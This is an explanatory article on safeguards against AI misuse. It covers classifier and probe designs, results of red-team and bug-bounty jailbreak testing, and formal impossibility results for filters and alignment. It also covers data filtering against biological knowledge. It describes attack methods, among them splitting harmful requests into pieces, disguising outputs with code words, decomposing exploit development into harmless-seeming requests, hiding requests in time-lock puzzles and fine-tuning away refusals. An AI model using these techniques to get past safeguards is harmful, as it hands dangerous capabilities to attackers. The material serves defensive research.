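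An automatic grader told the participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have watched for people who kept triggering them and trained the classifiers against whatever those people found. But the participants had only a week and were competing for a modest prize. The challenge shows that a universal jailbreak existed and that a small team could find it in days.

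### Why judging the output alone failed

Cunningham and colleagues report that further tests exposed two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together, so the request never reached the input classifier in one piece. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes in ways that could be understood only with the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive.

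Disguise makes a model's answers less accurate, because a model that must also encode its answer has less capacity for the problem itself. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack that used disguise and to 49% under another.

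The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the raw scores understate the loss. Claude normally scores 49.2 points above guessing. The more damaging attack left it 7.3 points above, or about 15% of the original margin, and the other left it 24 points above, or about 49%. Someone using the more damaging attack would get answers barely better than guesses, with no way to tell which were right. The difference between the two attacks is worrying for defenders because it suggests that people can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

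### Exchange classifiers and the two-stage cascade

The exchange classifier addressed both weaknesses. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens as the model writes. A request split into pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and a code word is much easier to understand beside the message that defined it. Anthropic did not have to train a new classifier, because the existing input classifier worked well when it received the answer too.

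Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities to compare the systems. They define one as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

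Seeing both sides of the conversation may not account for all of this gain. The exchange classifier was also a larger, more capable language model than the old output classifier. The two systems guarded different models too, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much.

Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier to reduce computation. In this two-stage cascade, the smaller classifier checks everything and sends anything suspicious to the larger one.

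The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A factor of three came from basing the large classifier on a newer language model. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute, so the obvious way to save more was to use a less compute-intensive first stage.

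Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the cascade and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The programme's results therefore don't show how well the cascade withstands more skilled attackers with better tools.

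### Reading the model's activations

For the first stage, which uses less compute, Anthropic used a linear probe that computes a score z at every token, where a high score indicates danger. Anthropic made two changes to the probe's training, and both proved essential.

One change smooths the scores. Instead of using the score at a single token, the training averages the latest 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

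Suppose one odd token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4 each. By itself, the odd token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average over all 16 is (8 − 60) / 16 = −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. A real attack usually produces high scores for many tokens in a row, which raises the average.

The other change concerns what the probe learns from a text that becomes harmful only halfway through. Imagine two answers that open with the same paragraph about laboratory safety. One goes on to explain a weapon and the other doesn't. With an ordinary penalty at every token, the probe would learn to give that paragraph a 50% probability of harm, since half the examples that begin that way carry a harmful label. But the paragraph is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each token by

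w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. The weights add up to 1, and most of the weight falls where the probe is most confident of harm. If a text had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, their weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. In the harmful answer, the opening paragraph barely counts, so the probe can score it as harmless at no cost. In the harmless answer, a mistaken high score receives almost all the weight and a heavy penalty. This suits a system in which one high score is enough to stop an answer.

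Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by human testers. It missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges when it used all the model's layers, and more when it used only some. The probe beat the small classifier from the cascade and nearly matched the large one, although it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Leaving out either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse.

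The probe worked best when combined with a separate classifier. Their mistakes were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so each caught attacks that the other missed. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they reported results on, which normally makes results look too good, but this probably mattered little because equal weights did almost as well.

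In the finished system, the score for an exchange that the probe passes on is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the system would let the exchange through, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one.

Anthropic estimates the added cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, since an attacker can control what the model writes more easily than its activations. This is plausible, but the 7,000 exchanges could not test it because nobody had adapted the attacks in them to the probe. Direct attacks on the finished system are a better test.

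### How strong the evidence is

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the finished system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The vulnerability did not work on all eight questions. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with costs scaled so that the oldest system's cost is 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Cost | Share of traffic refused |
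|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is certain. The fall in vulnerabilities, from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand queries, is less certain because the second figure comes from a single discovery. The usual method for counts this small is to treat the discoveries as random events (a Poisson process) and calculate the range of underlying rates that would fit them. The 95% interval is about 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand queries for the oldest system and about 0.0001 to 0.028 for the newest, so the two overlap for most of their length.

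Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference between the two systems. The newest received about 22% of the queries that testers sent to the two. If both were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the newest system, and the chance of finding no more than one there would be about 15%. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the result, and the numbers do not establish that the newest system is harder to break than the oldest.

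The evidence for exchange classifiers as a group is better. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If the newer systems were no better, the probability of a result at least this favourable would be between 4% and 5%. This calculation still assumes that the tests were otherwise alike, but Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions for the last two systems, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The larger reward and extra information should have helped attackers, so they may have made the newer systems look worse than they are. The new questions could have shifted the figures in either direction.

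The number of queries is also an uncertain measure of effort, because one tester may use a program to send a thousand small variations while another thinks for an hour before sending one. The fastest attack times are hard to compare because they depend partly on how many vulnerabilities are known. The fastest successful attack on the newest system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest on any of the other three. But the newest system had only one known vulnerability and the oldest had 13, so there were more chances for a short time to occur on the oldest.

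Anthropic says that the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% below that of the original classifiers. But the original figure, 0.38% from January 2025, came from a small sample and a different set of rules. In the table, Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system with their own implementation of the old design on real traffic, and the rate falls from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The main achievement was a good classifier that needs little enough compute to run on all traffic. It protects about as well as the exchange classifier, which needs more compute, and possibly better.

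### How long it takes to break a guarded model

Outside testers use a simpler measure, the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute compared two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break through the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break through the newer model's. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

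The expert needed only 10 minutes with the older model because a jailbreak for it was already public. For the newer model, the expert had to develop one, which took seven hours. The attacks then worked on 98% of requests to the older model and 89% of requests to the newer one. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Protection in other fields was much weaker. On one model, an expert needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology and 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives the same times in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* and adds that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and developers' effort on safeguards seemed to matter much more. Greater capability can even help an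 attacker if the model understands a language or code that a weaker classifier does not.

The institute credits the progress in biology to several changes, including better safety training, classifiers such as Anthropic's, and faster repair of known weaknesses. Comparing two whole systems does not show how much each change contributed. The gap between fields on the same model is a little more informative. Refusal training usually covers many kinds of harm, while developers often build classifiers for just one or two, which the institute names as one reason for the gap. This suggests that the classifiers contributed a good deal, but the gap may also exist because developers train hardest on biology, or because a field with fewer harmless uses is easier to guard.

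In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Classifiers in the products of 2026

Other developers arrived at similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about a dangerous subject such as biology and a second, which uses more compute, examines them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect misuse in cybersecurity. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into training the model itself to refuse. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were different, so these figures are not comparable with the 14% of jailbreaks that Claude blocked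 by itself in early 2025, but they suggest that trained refusals have become a much more serious obstacle to jailbreaks.

Anthropic relied more heavily on classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said that governments, private companies and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Soon after the release, someone announced a jailbreak. Anthropic disputed the claim and, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, pointed to the strength of its classifiers and the extensive testing before release. A filter outside the model makes an attack harder because one prompt has to defeat both the model's refusals and the filter.

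This protection caused false alarms for users. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, on the grounds that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. According to early figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, fewer than 5% of sessions were diverted to a weaker model at least once. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Sonnet 4.5's system flagged, because a session can contain many queries, but Fable 5's users clearly ran into the classifiers far more often.

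Better classifiers can remove only some of these false alarms. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited ones, such as writing ransomware, to harmless ones, such as debugging. The groups in between cover activities that both criminals and security professionals carry out, such as breaking into a network, which professionals do routinely to test its defences. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether the network's owner has agreed, so Anthropic blocks the riskier activities for the general public and checks the identity of people who need them.

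Anthropic has also proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak therefore becomes less severe as other tools gain the same abilities. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the bypass that led it to retrain its cyber classifier in the summer. It found that weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic has an interest in rating its own product's failures as less severe.

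The most detailed recent results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The model's cybersecurity safeguards combine a probe and a classifier in the same way as the system for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave longer tasks extra weight in the training data because they allow more serious misuse. The classifiers now let people search for weaknesses in source code but not in compiled programs, since attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled version.

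Without these classifiers, the same model wrote a complete working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts in a test based on an old version of Firefox. The public version sends flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Because the classifiers triggered on every cyber test that Anthropic ran, the public version performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tests.

Classifiers can also make up for lapses in a model's training, which gives developers good reason to keep them as a second barrier when refusals vary from one version to the next. Without its safeguards, the new model behaved worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, in long conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic reports that the safeguards helped reduce this effect.

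Three outside groups attacked the cyber safeguards. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing usable as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get answers to 200 questions, half of them harmful and half dual-use, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions. It also found weaknesses in sample code, which the rules permit, but could not produce a working exploit.

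Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known weaknesses. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the classifiers blocked requests that stated the goal openly. But in ten sessions, the testers divided the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them. In four of these sessions, the testers got a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

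Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have done about as well without help, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. No one appears to have run that comparison, and the result may change as weaker models improve. The method is difficult for an exchange classifier to stop because the rules allow every exchange it sees, and only the combination serves a harmful purpose. To detect that purpose, a developer has to connect requests across conversations, which OpenAI says it has improved for Astra. Even a developer that keeps every conversation will see only part of the work if the rest is done on another company's model or on an open-weight model at home.

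## What the impossibility proofs show, from Cohen in 1984 to 2025

Better filters can make attacks slower and rarer, but researchers have proved that no perfect filter can exist for some detection problems. The first proof was about viruses, and the most recent are about language models. Each proof depends on assumptions about what the attacker can build and how much the detector can compute, and real systems often don't meet those assumptions.

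### Cohen's contradictory program

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a perfect detector, D, existed. D takes any program, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. An attacker can then write a program that contains D and runs it on the program's own code. If D reports a virus, the program does nothing. If D reports no virus, the program infects another program.

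D is wrong in both cases, because the program infects nothing when D reports a virus and infects a file when D reports that it is harmless. The attacker can write such a program for any detector, so no detector is right about every program. Cohen used the same argument to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent.

Watching what programs do doesn't avoid the problem. A program may infect others only when it receives a certain input, so a behavioural detector would have to recognise that input in advance, and Cohen showed that this is the same problem as the original one. Even a perfect detector would also flag some harmless software, because his definition of a virus includes some legitimate programs. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, which meets the definition when it compiles a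 new version of itself.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans derives the same result from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes any program P, changes it so that it cannot alter real files, and attaches code that infects a file once P has finished. The combined program infects something only if P stops, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. Similar arguments work for almost any behaviour, so redefining "malicious" would not help.

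Evans also explains why the proof doesn't make antivirus software hopeless. One reason is that a real computer has limited memory, so a detector could in principle run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is useless in practice, because even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A better reason is that the proof only establishes that every detector makes at least one mistake, so it doesn't rule out a detector that is wrong about one program in a billion.

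A defender can also change what a program can do instead of judging whether it is malicious, for example by redirecting its changes to temporary copies of files. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such tools could not be perfect, but it is hard to specify which actions are malicious without blocking useful ones.

Cohen still saw some use in detection. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) repeated the proof but noted that a detector can be built to catch any particular virus, although some other virus can always get past that detector.

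Cohen suggested accepting some errors and reporting any event that was rare enough in normal use. He warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it. Attackers did not need the contradictory program from his proof, because crypting services were enough to evade detection.

### Known viruses that are still hard to identify

Cohen's proof left open the possibility of a perfect detector for each known virus. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White proved that this is impossible too, using a virus with one replaceable part. As 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains, each copy runs this part first and stops if it returns "true". If it returns "false", the copy spreads and replaces the part with a random program.

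Suppose C is a detector for this virus. One of the random programs that could fill the gap runs C on the whole file and returns the result. If C flags the file as the virus, the file stops without spreading, so C has raised a false alarm. If C doesn't flag the file, it spreads, so C has missed a virus.

Chess and White claimed only a modest practical effect for this result. The result disproved the belief that anyone with a copy of a virus can always build a detector for it with no false positives. But a detector could flag every file with this structure, whatever the replaceable part contained. It would catch every copy, and its only false positives would be oddly built programs that ordinary users are very unlikely to have.

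Time is another obstacle. The computer scientist Spinellis proved that reliable detection is NP-complete even for known viruses of limited length. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The standard example is finding out whether a logical formula with many true-or-false variables has any combination of values that makes it true.

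Spinellis described a virus that carries such a formula. Each new generation tries the next combination and records whether any has worked so far. To decide whether a file marked "worked" could descend from the original virus, a detector has to determine whether the formula has a solution. With six variables there are 64 combinations to try, but with 60 there are more than 10^18.

Here too, a slightly less accurate detector is enough. It can ignore the record and search only for the code the virus uses to copy itself, and this search takes time proportional to the length of the file. It will wrongly flag a file whose record could never have arisen, but Spinellis thought users would tolerate that. He was more concerned that viruses might vary so much that any pattern loose enough to catch them would also match many legitimate files.

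### Time-lock puzzles

Cohen's proof applies to a text filter only if the text is computer code and the filter has to predict what the code will do. The proof relies on a program that can run the detector and then change its own behavior based on the result. Ordinary text, such as a recipe, stays the same whether or not the filter flags it.

Cryptography can also defeat a detector, by making a message look random to anyone who has neither the key nor enough time to decode it. In *Using Mobile Agent Results to Create Hard-To-Detect Computer Viruses*, Wang (2000) used a cryptographic assumption to design viruses without fixed signatures, but described the results as only of theoretical interest. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) applied cryptography to AI filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

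Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. It hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a chosen amount of computation. The sender multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and also picks a number r. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only r and n must square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. But the sender knows p and q, and can first replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

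For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. Squaring r ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 straight away. Anyone can factor 77, but in a real puzzle n is far too large to factor by known methods, and t can be in the billions.

Cryptographers assume that no shortcut exists for people who don't know the factors. Decades of experience support this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A large enough quantum computer would break this version, though cryptographers have designed other versions that may resist quantum attacks.

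### Harmful prompts that look innocent

Ball and colleagues start with a program that writes harmless prompts, for example by imitating ordinary users. The program makes random choices as it writes, so a string of random bits determines each prompt. The researchers replace those bits with a time-lock puzzle that hides a harmful request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish it from random bits, so it can't distinguish the resulting prompt from the program's harmless ones.

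They also construct a model that works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. Given a genuinely innocent prompt, the model almost always finds nothing hidden and answers normally. They prove in Theorem 1 that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a source of harmful prompts and a model that answers them, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

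The proof needs several assumptions besides the security of the puzzle. The innocent prompts must contain enough randomness to hide a puzzle, and the model must have a description of how those prompts are generated. Harmful requests must be rare among all possible hidden messages, or innocent prompts would decode to harmful requests by accident. The filter must also let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything.

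"Much faster" means that if the model can take t steps, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million. A filter that uses a tenth as much computation as the model does not obviously meet this condition.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the work, that the assumption is realistic because companies use filters much smaller than their main models. Size is an imperfect measure, though, because the puzzle limits the number of steps taken one after another, and a larger model does much of its extra work in parallel. The length of the model's reasoning may matter more. For example, a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers takes a million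 layer-steps in sequence, while a filter with 30 layers that reads the prompt once takes 30.

Two further theorems in the 2025 paper cover much more powerful filters, whose running time can grow as any polynomial in the size of the problem. But these theorems make a stronger assumption about the model, that it either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that attackers can use to encrypt requests to it.

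Ball and colleagues also considered filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. They showed that such a filter can fail if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the text, survives the rewriting, because an attacker can use the mark to trigger a model built to detect it. No known watermark survives every kind of rewriting, so this result applies only to filters that make limited changes.

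### Harmful outputs that look safe

Theorem 1 applies to filters that see only the prompt. An exchange classifier also sees the answer, which the model produces after solving the puzzle. If the answer gives weapon instructions in plain language, the classifier doesn't need to solve the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem on output filters (Theorem 4 in the 2025 paper) concerns harm that is hard to recognise.

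The theorem uses a harm measure, which scores every output by what it eventually leads to in the world. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure. For any model whose outputs are varied enough to hide a puzzle, Ball and colleagues construct a second model that runs about as fast, and a harm measure that rates the second model's outputs as harmful. If the puzzle is secure, no efficient filter can tell these outputs from those of the original model, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

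This construction reverses the earlier one. The second model hides a puzzle in the random choices it makes while writing, and the harm measure solves the puzzle and scores the message inside. In the strongest version, solving the puzzle would take longer than any efficient filter could run.

This makes the theorem less worrying for ordinary misuse, because a criminal could not read such an answer either. A shorter puzzle would weaken the theorem but make the threat more realistic. An attacker who can spend a week decoding an answer has about 300,000 times as long as a filter that must decide within two seconds. Virus scanners had the same disadvantage against viruses that delayed their decryption.

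Ball and colleagues illustrate hidden harm with a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Such harm may be hard to spot because it depends on facts about the clients and the company, but a well-informed filter could learn those facts. The theorem proves that undetectable harm exists under some definition of harm, but it does not settle whether discrimination in a business plan is undetectable in this sense.

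### Whether judgment can sit outside the model

From these results, Ball and colleagues concluded in 2025 that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They argued that a filter much weaker than the model can be fooled, while one as capable as the model has to be aligned too, and if developers knew how to align it, they could use it in place of the model. Ball and colleagues directed this argument against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard powerful AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

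The theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT. The proof takes an honest model and builds a malicious one around it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the work as proof that filtered systems can never be completely safe, which is too strong if it refers to the products people use now.

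Ball and colleagues have two good replies. First, a regulator who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample rules out a guarantee. Second, flaws that look artificial can matter. People had regarded one weakness in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency system, as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. Both replies are weaker for a developer who trained the model and has no reason to think it contains a hidden puzzle-solver.

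The 2026 paper adds small experiments with two lightweight filters. Many existing jailbreaks got past them, and usually more got through when the model had to do extra work to recover the request. This supports the idea that attackers can exploit a filter's limited computation, but it is weak evidence about stronger systems. The count of answers that passed the output filter also did not distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

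An imperfect filter can also be useful if it makes attacks take more time and money. Neither theorem limits how far developers can raise the time and money needed to attack an honestly trained model.

The other half of the dilemma is weaker still. A filter may be able to judge a plan without being able to write one, so a capable filter can't necessarily replace the model. It also doesn't have to check everything. If a first stage forwarded only 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe did, a second filter as expensive as the model would add only about 5.5% to the cost. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although attackers might find prompts that fool it too.

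The first stage would still have to detect the hidden request, and Theorem 1 implies that a fast filter reading only the prompt might not. The theorems on external filters do not cover a linear probe, which reads the model's activations. These may reveal the request once the model has solved the puzzle, but a probe is not guaranteed to work. SoS-VO's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes earlier research on planting backdoors (hidden ways to control a model) that are as hard to detect as modern encryption is to break. The proofs mostly concerned relatively simple models, but they are a reason not to assume that access to a model's internals will expose everything.

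The abstract of the 2026 paper no longer mentions intelligence and judgment. It concludes that filters without access to the model's internals cannot guarantee safety. The paper also recommends that government auditors have access to the weights. The theorems support this narrower conclusion about filters much better. They give a good reason to look inside models, but they don't show that whatever inspects a model must be part of it.

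### The matching limit on training

Training has an impossibility result of its own. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, a long enough prompt can bring it back. They treat a model as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the initial weight of P₋. When a prompt contains text that P₋ is more likely to produce than P₊ is, the model's predictions shift towards those of P₋, as Bayes' theorem requires.

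Suppose the bad part's initial weight, α, is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under the bad part as under the good part. After six sentences the two parts have about equal weight, and after eight the bad part has about 100 times the weight of the good part. If better training cut α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only three more sentences to get the same result.

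The general formula for a sufficient prompt length, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here β measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two parts, and ε is how close the model must come to behaving as badly as the bad part. This ε is unrelated to the one in the theorem on prompt filters. In the example, β is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 8.6, so nine sentences are enough.

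Choosing the best of several answers doesn't help much. If the model writes n answers and a perfect judge picks the best-behaved one, the sufficient length grows by only log(n)/β, which in the example is three more sentences for 1,000 answers. Refusals during a conversation help more, because the model's own well-behaved replies become part of the text and shift the model back towards the good part.

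Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, using a copy they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. For a behaviour they called agreeableness, the estimated prompt length was about three sentences, close to what the model needed in practice. They also conjectured, from some evidence, that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, which would make it easier to trigger.

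The result depends on the bad part staying bad after any prompt and staying distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt becomes. A real model may not divide into two such parts. If training made it more careful as suspicious text accumulated, it might have no persistently bad part for the prompt to strengthen. The experiments did not test whether models trained to refuse weapons requests behave like the mixture. Limiting prompt length would help in theory, but a limit of a few sentences would make most products useless.

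The prompts in this proof are also easy to notice, because they consist of text typical of the bad behaviour, so a separate filter could block many of them. The prompts that Ball and colleagues constructed are hidden from a fast filter, but they work only on a specially built model. Neither proof shows that every honestly trained model with a filter has a prompt that defeats both. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that such prompts are common in practice, and only experiments can show how much work it takes to find them.

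Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about a model's behaviour, so it doesn't limit what developers can achieve by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

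## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training, 2025 and 2026

Removing dangerous material from training data works because no prompt can make a model recall a fact it never learned, whereas a long enough prompt may bring back a behaviour that training has only made rare. Removal matters most for open-weight models, whose developers cannot count on filters or refusals once the weights are public. Experiments since 2025 have shown that it can keep a model ignorant of a subject with little loss of other knowledge, but also that someone with the right data can often teach the model that subject cheaply.

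### Why open weights defeat filters and refusals

An output filter is a separate program, so someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without it, even if the developer supplies it with the model.

Refusals take a little more work to remove, because they are part of the weights. People usually remove them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which several hundred steps or fewer undid safety training, including methods designed to resist fine-tuning.

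Fine-tuning can also remove protection by accident. Circuit breaking, one of the best defences of this kind, trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous material. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on ordinary Wikipedia text, it quickly regained the suppressed knowledge. A company could cause the same effect by adapting the model to its own documents.

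Developers can fix a weakness in a closed model after release, but they cannot recall the copies of an open one. UK AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. An ability that one company restricts with classifiers may therefore appear within months in an open model with no working safeguards.

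### How removal works

The developer scores every document in the training data for how dangerous it is, replaces those above a threshold with harmless ones, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Starting from scratch is essential because a model already trained on the dangerous documents keeps much of what it learned from them.

The training data contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, so scoring each one must take little computation. O'Brien and colleagues used two stages, much like the cascade of output classifiers described earlier. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every document for these terms and cleared those with fewer than two, which were about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then separated dangerous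 biology from ordinary biology in the rest. The process took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips and used less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Deleting documents leaves less text and, in particular, less science. O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps with documents that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had judged harmless, so the model was still trained on plenty of biology, without the part they wanted to withhold.

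This classifier's task is easier than an output filter's. It runs before the model exists, so no user is waiting for an answer, and most of the people who wrote the documents had no reason to disguise them. A false positive removes one harmless document, and other documents usually cover the same facts. Missed documents are the greater worry. Suppose 10,000 documents in a collection explain some dangerous technique, and the classifier catches 99% of them. The model will still be trained on the other 100, and only an experiment can show whether those are enough for it to learn the technique.

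### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 and revised it in 2026. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on all the data. For another, they removed every document with two or more of the listed terms, without checking those documents with the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

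O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions, to measure what the models had learned. The questions cover knowledge that would help with a biological weapon but is not itself dangerous, so the test is a proxy for the real danger. A model can also beat chance without that knowledge. Guessing among the four options should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

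The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other language models could not reliably answer from the options alone. For the other, with 1,076 questions, they gave the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it assigned. The models trained on the reduced data scored close to guessing on this second version. Their scores fell less on the multiple-choice version, where circuit breaking lowered scores more than reducing the data did. On general knowledge, common sense, and high-school and college biology, the models trained on the reduced data did about as well as the ordinary model.

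The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the threat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models improved but still performed well below the model trained on unfiltered data. Earlier protections, added after pretraining, had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

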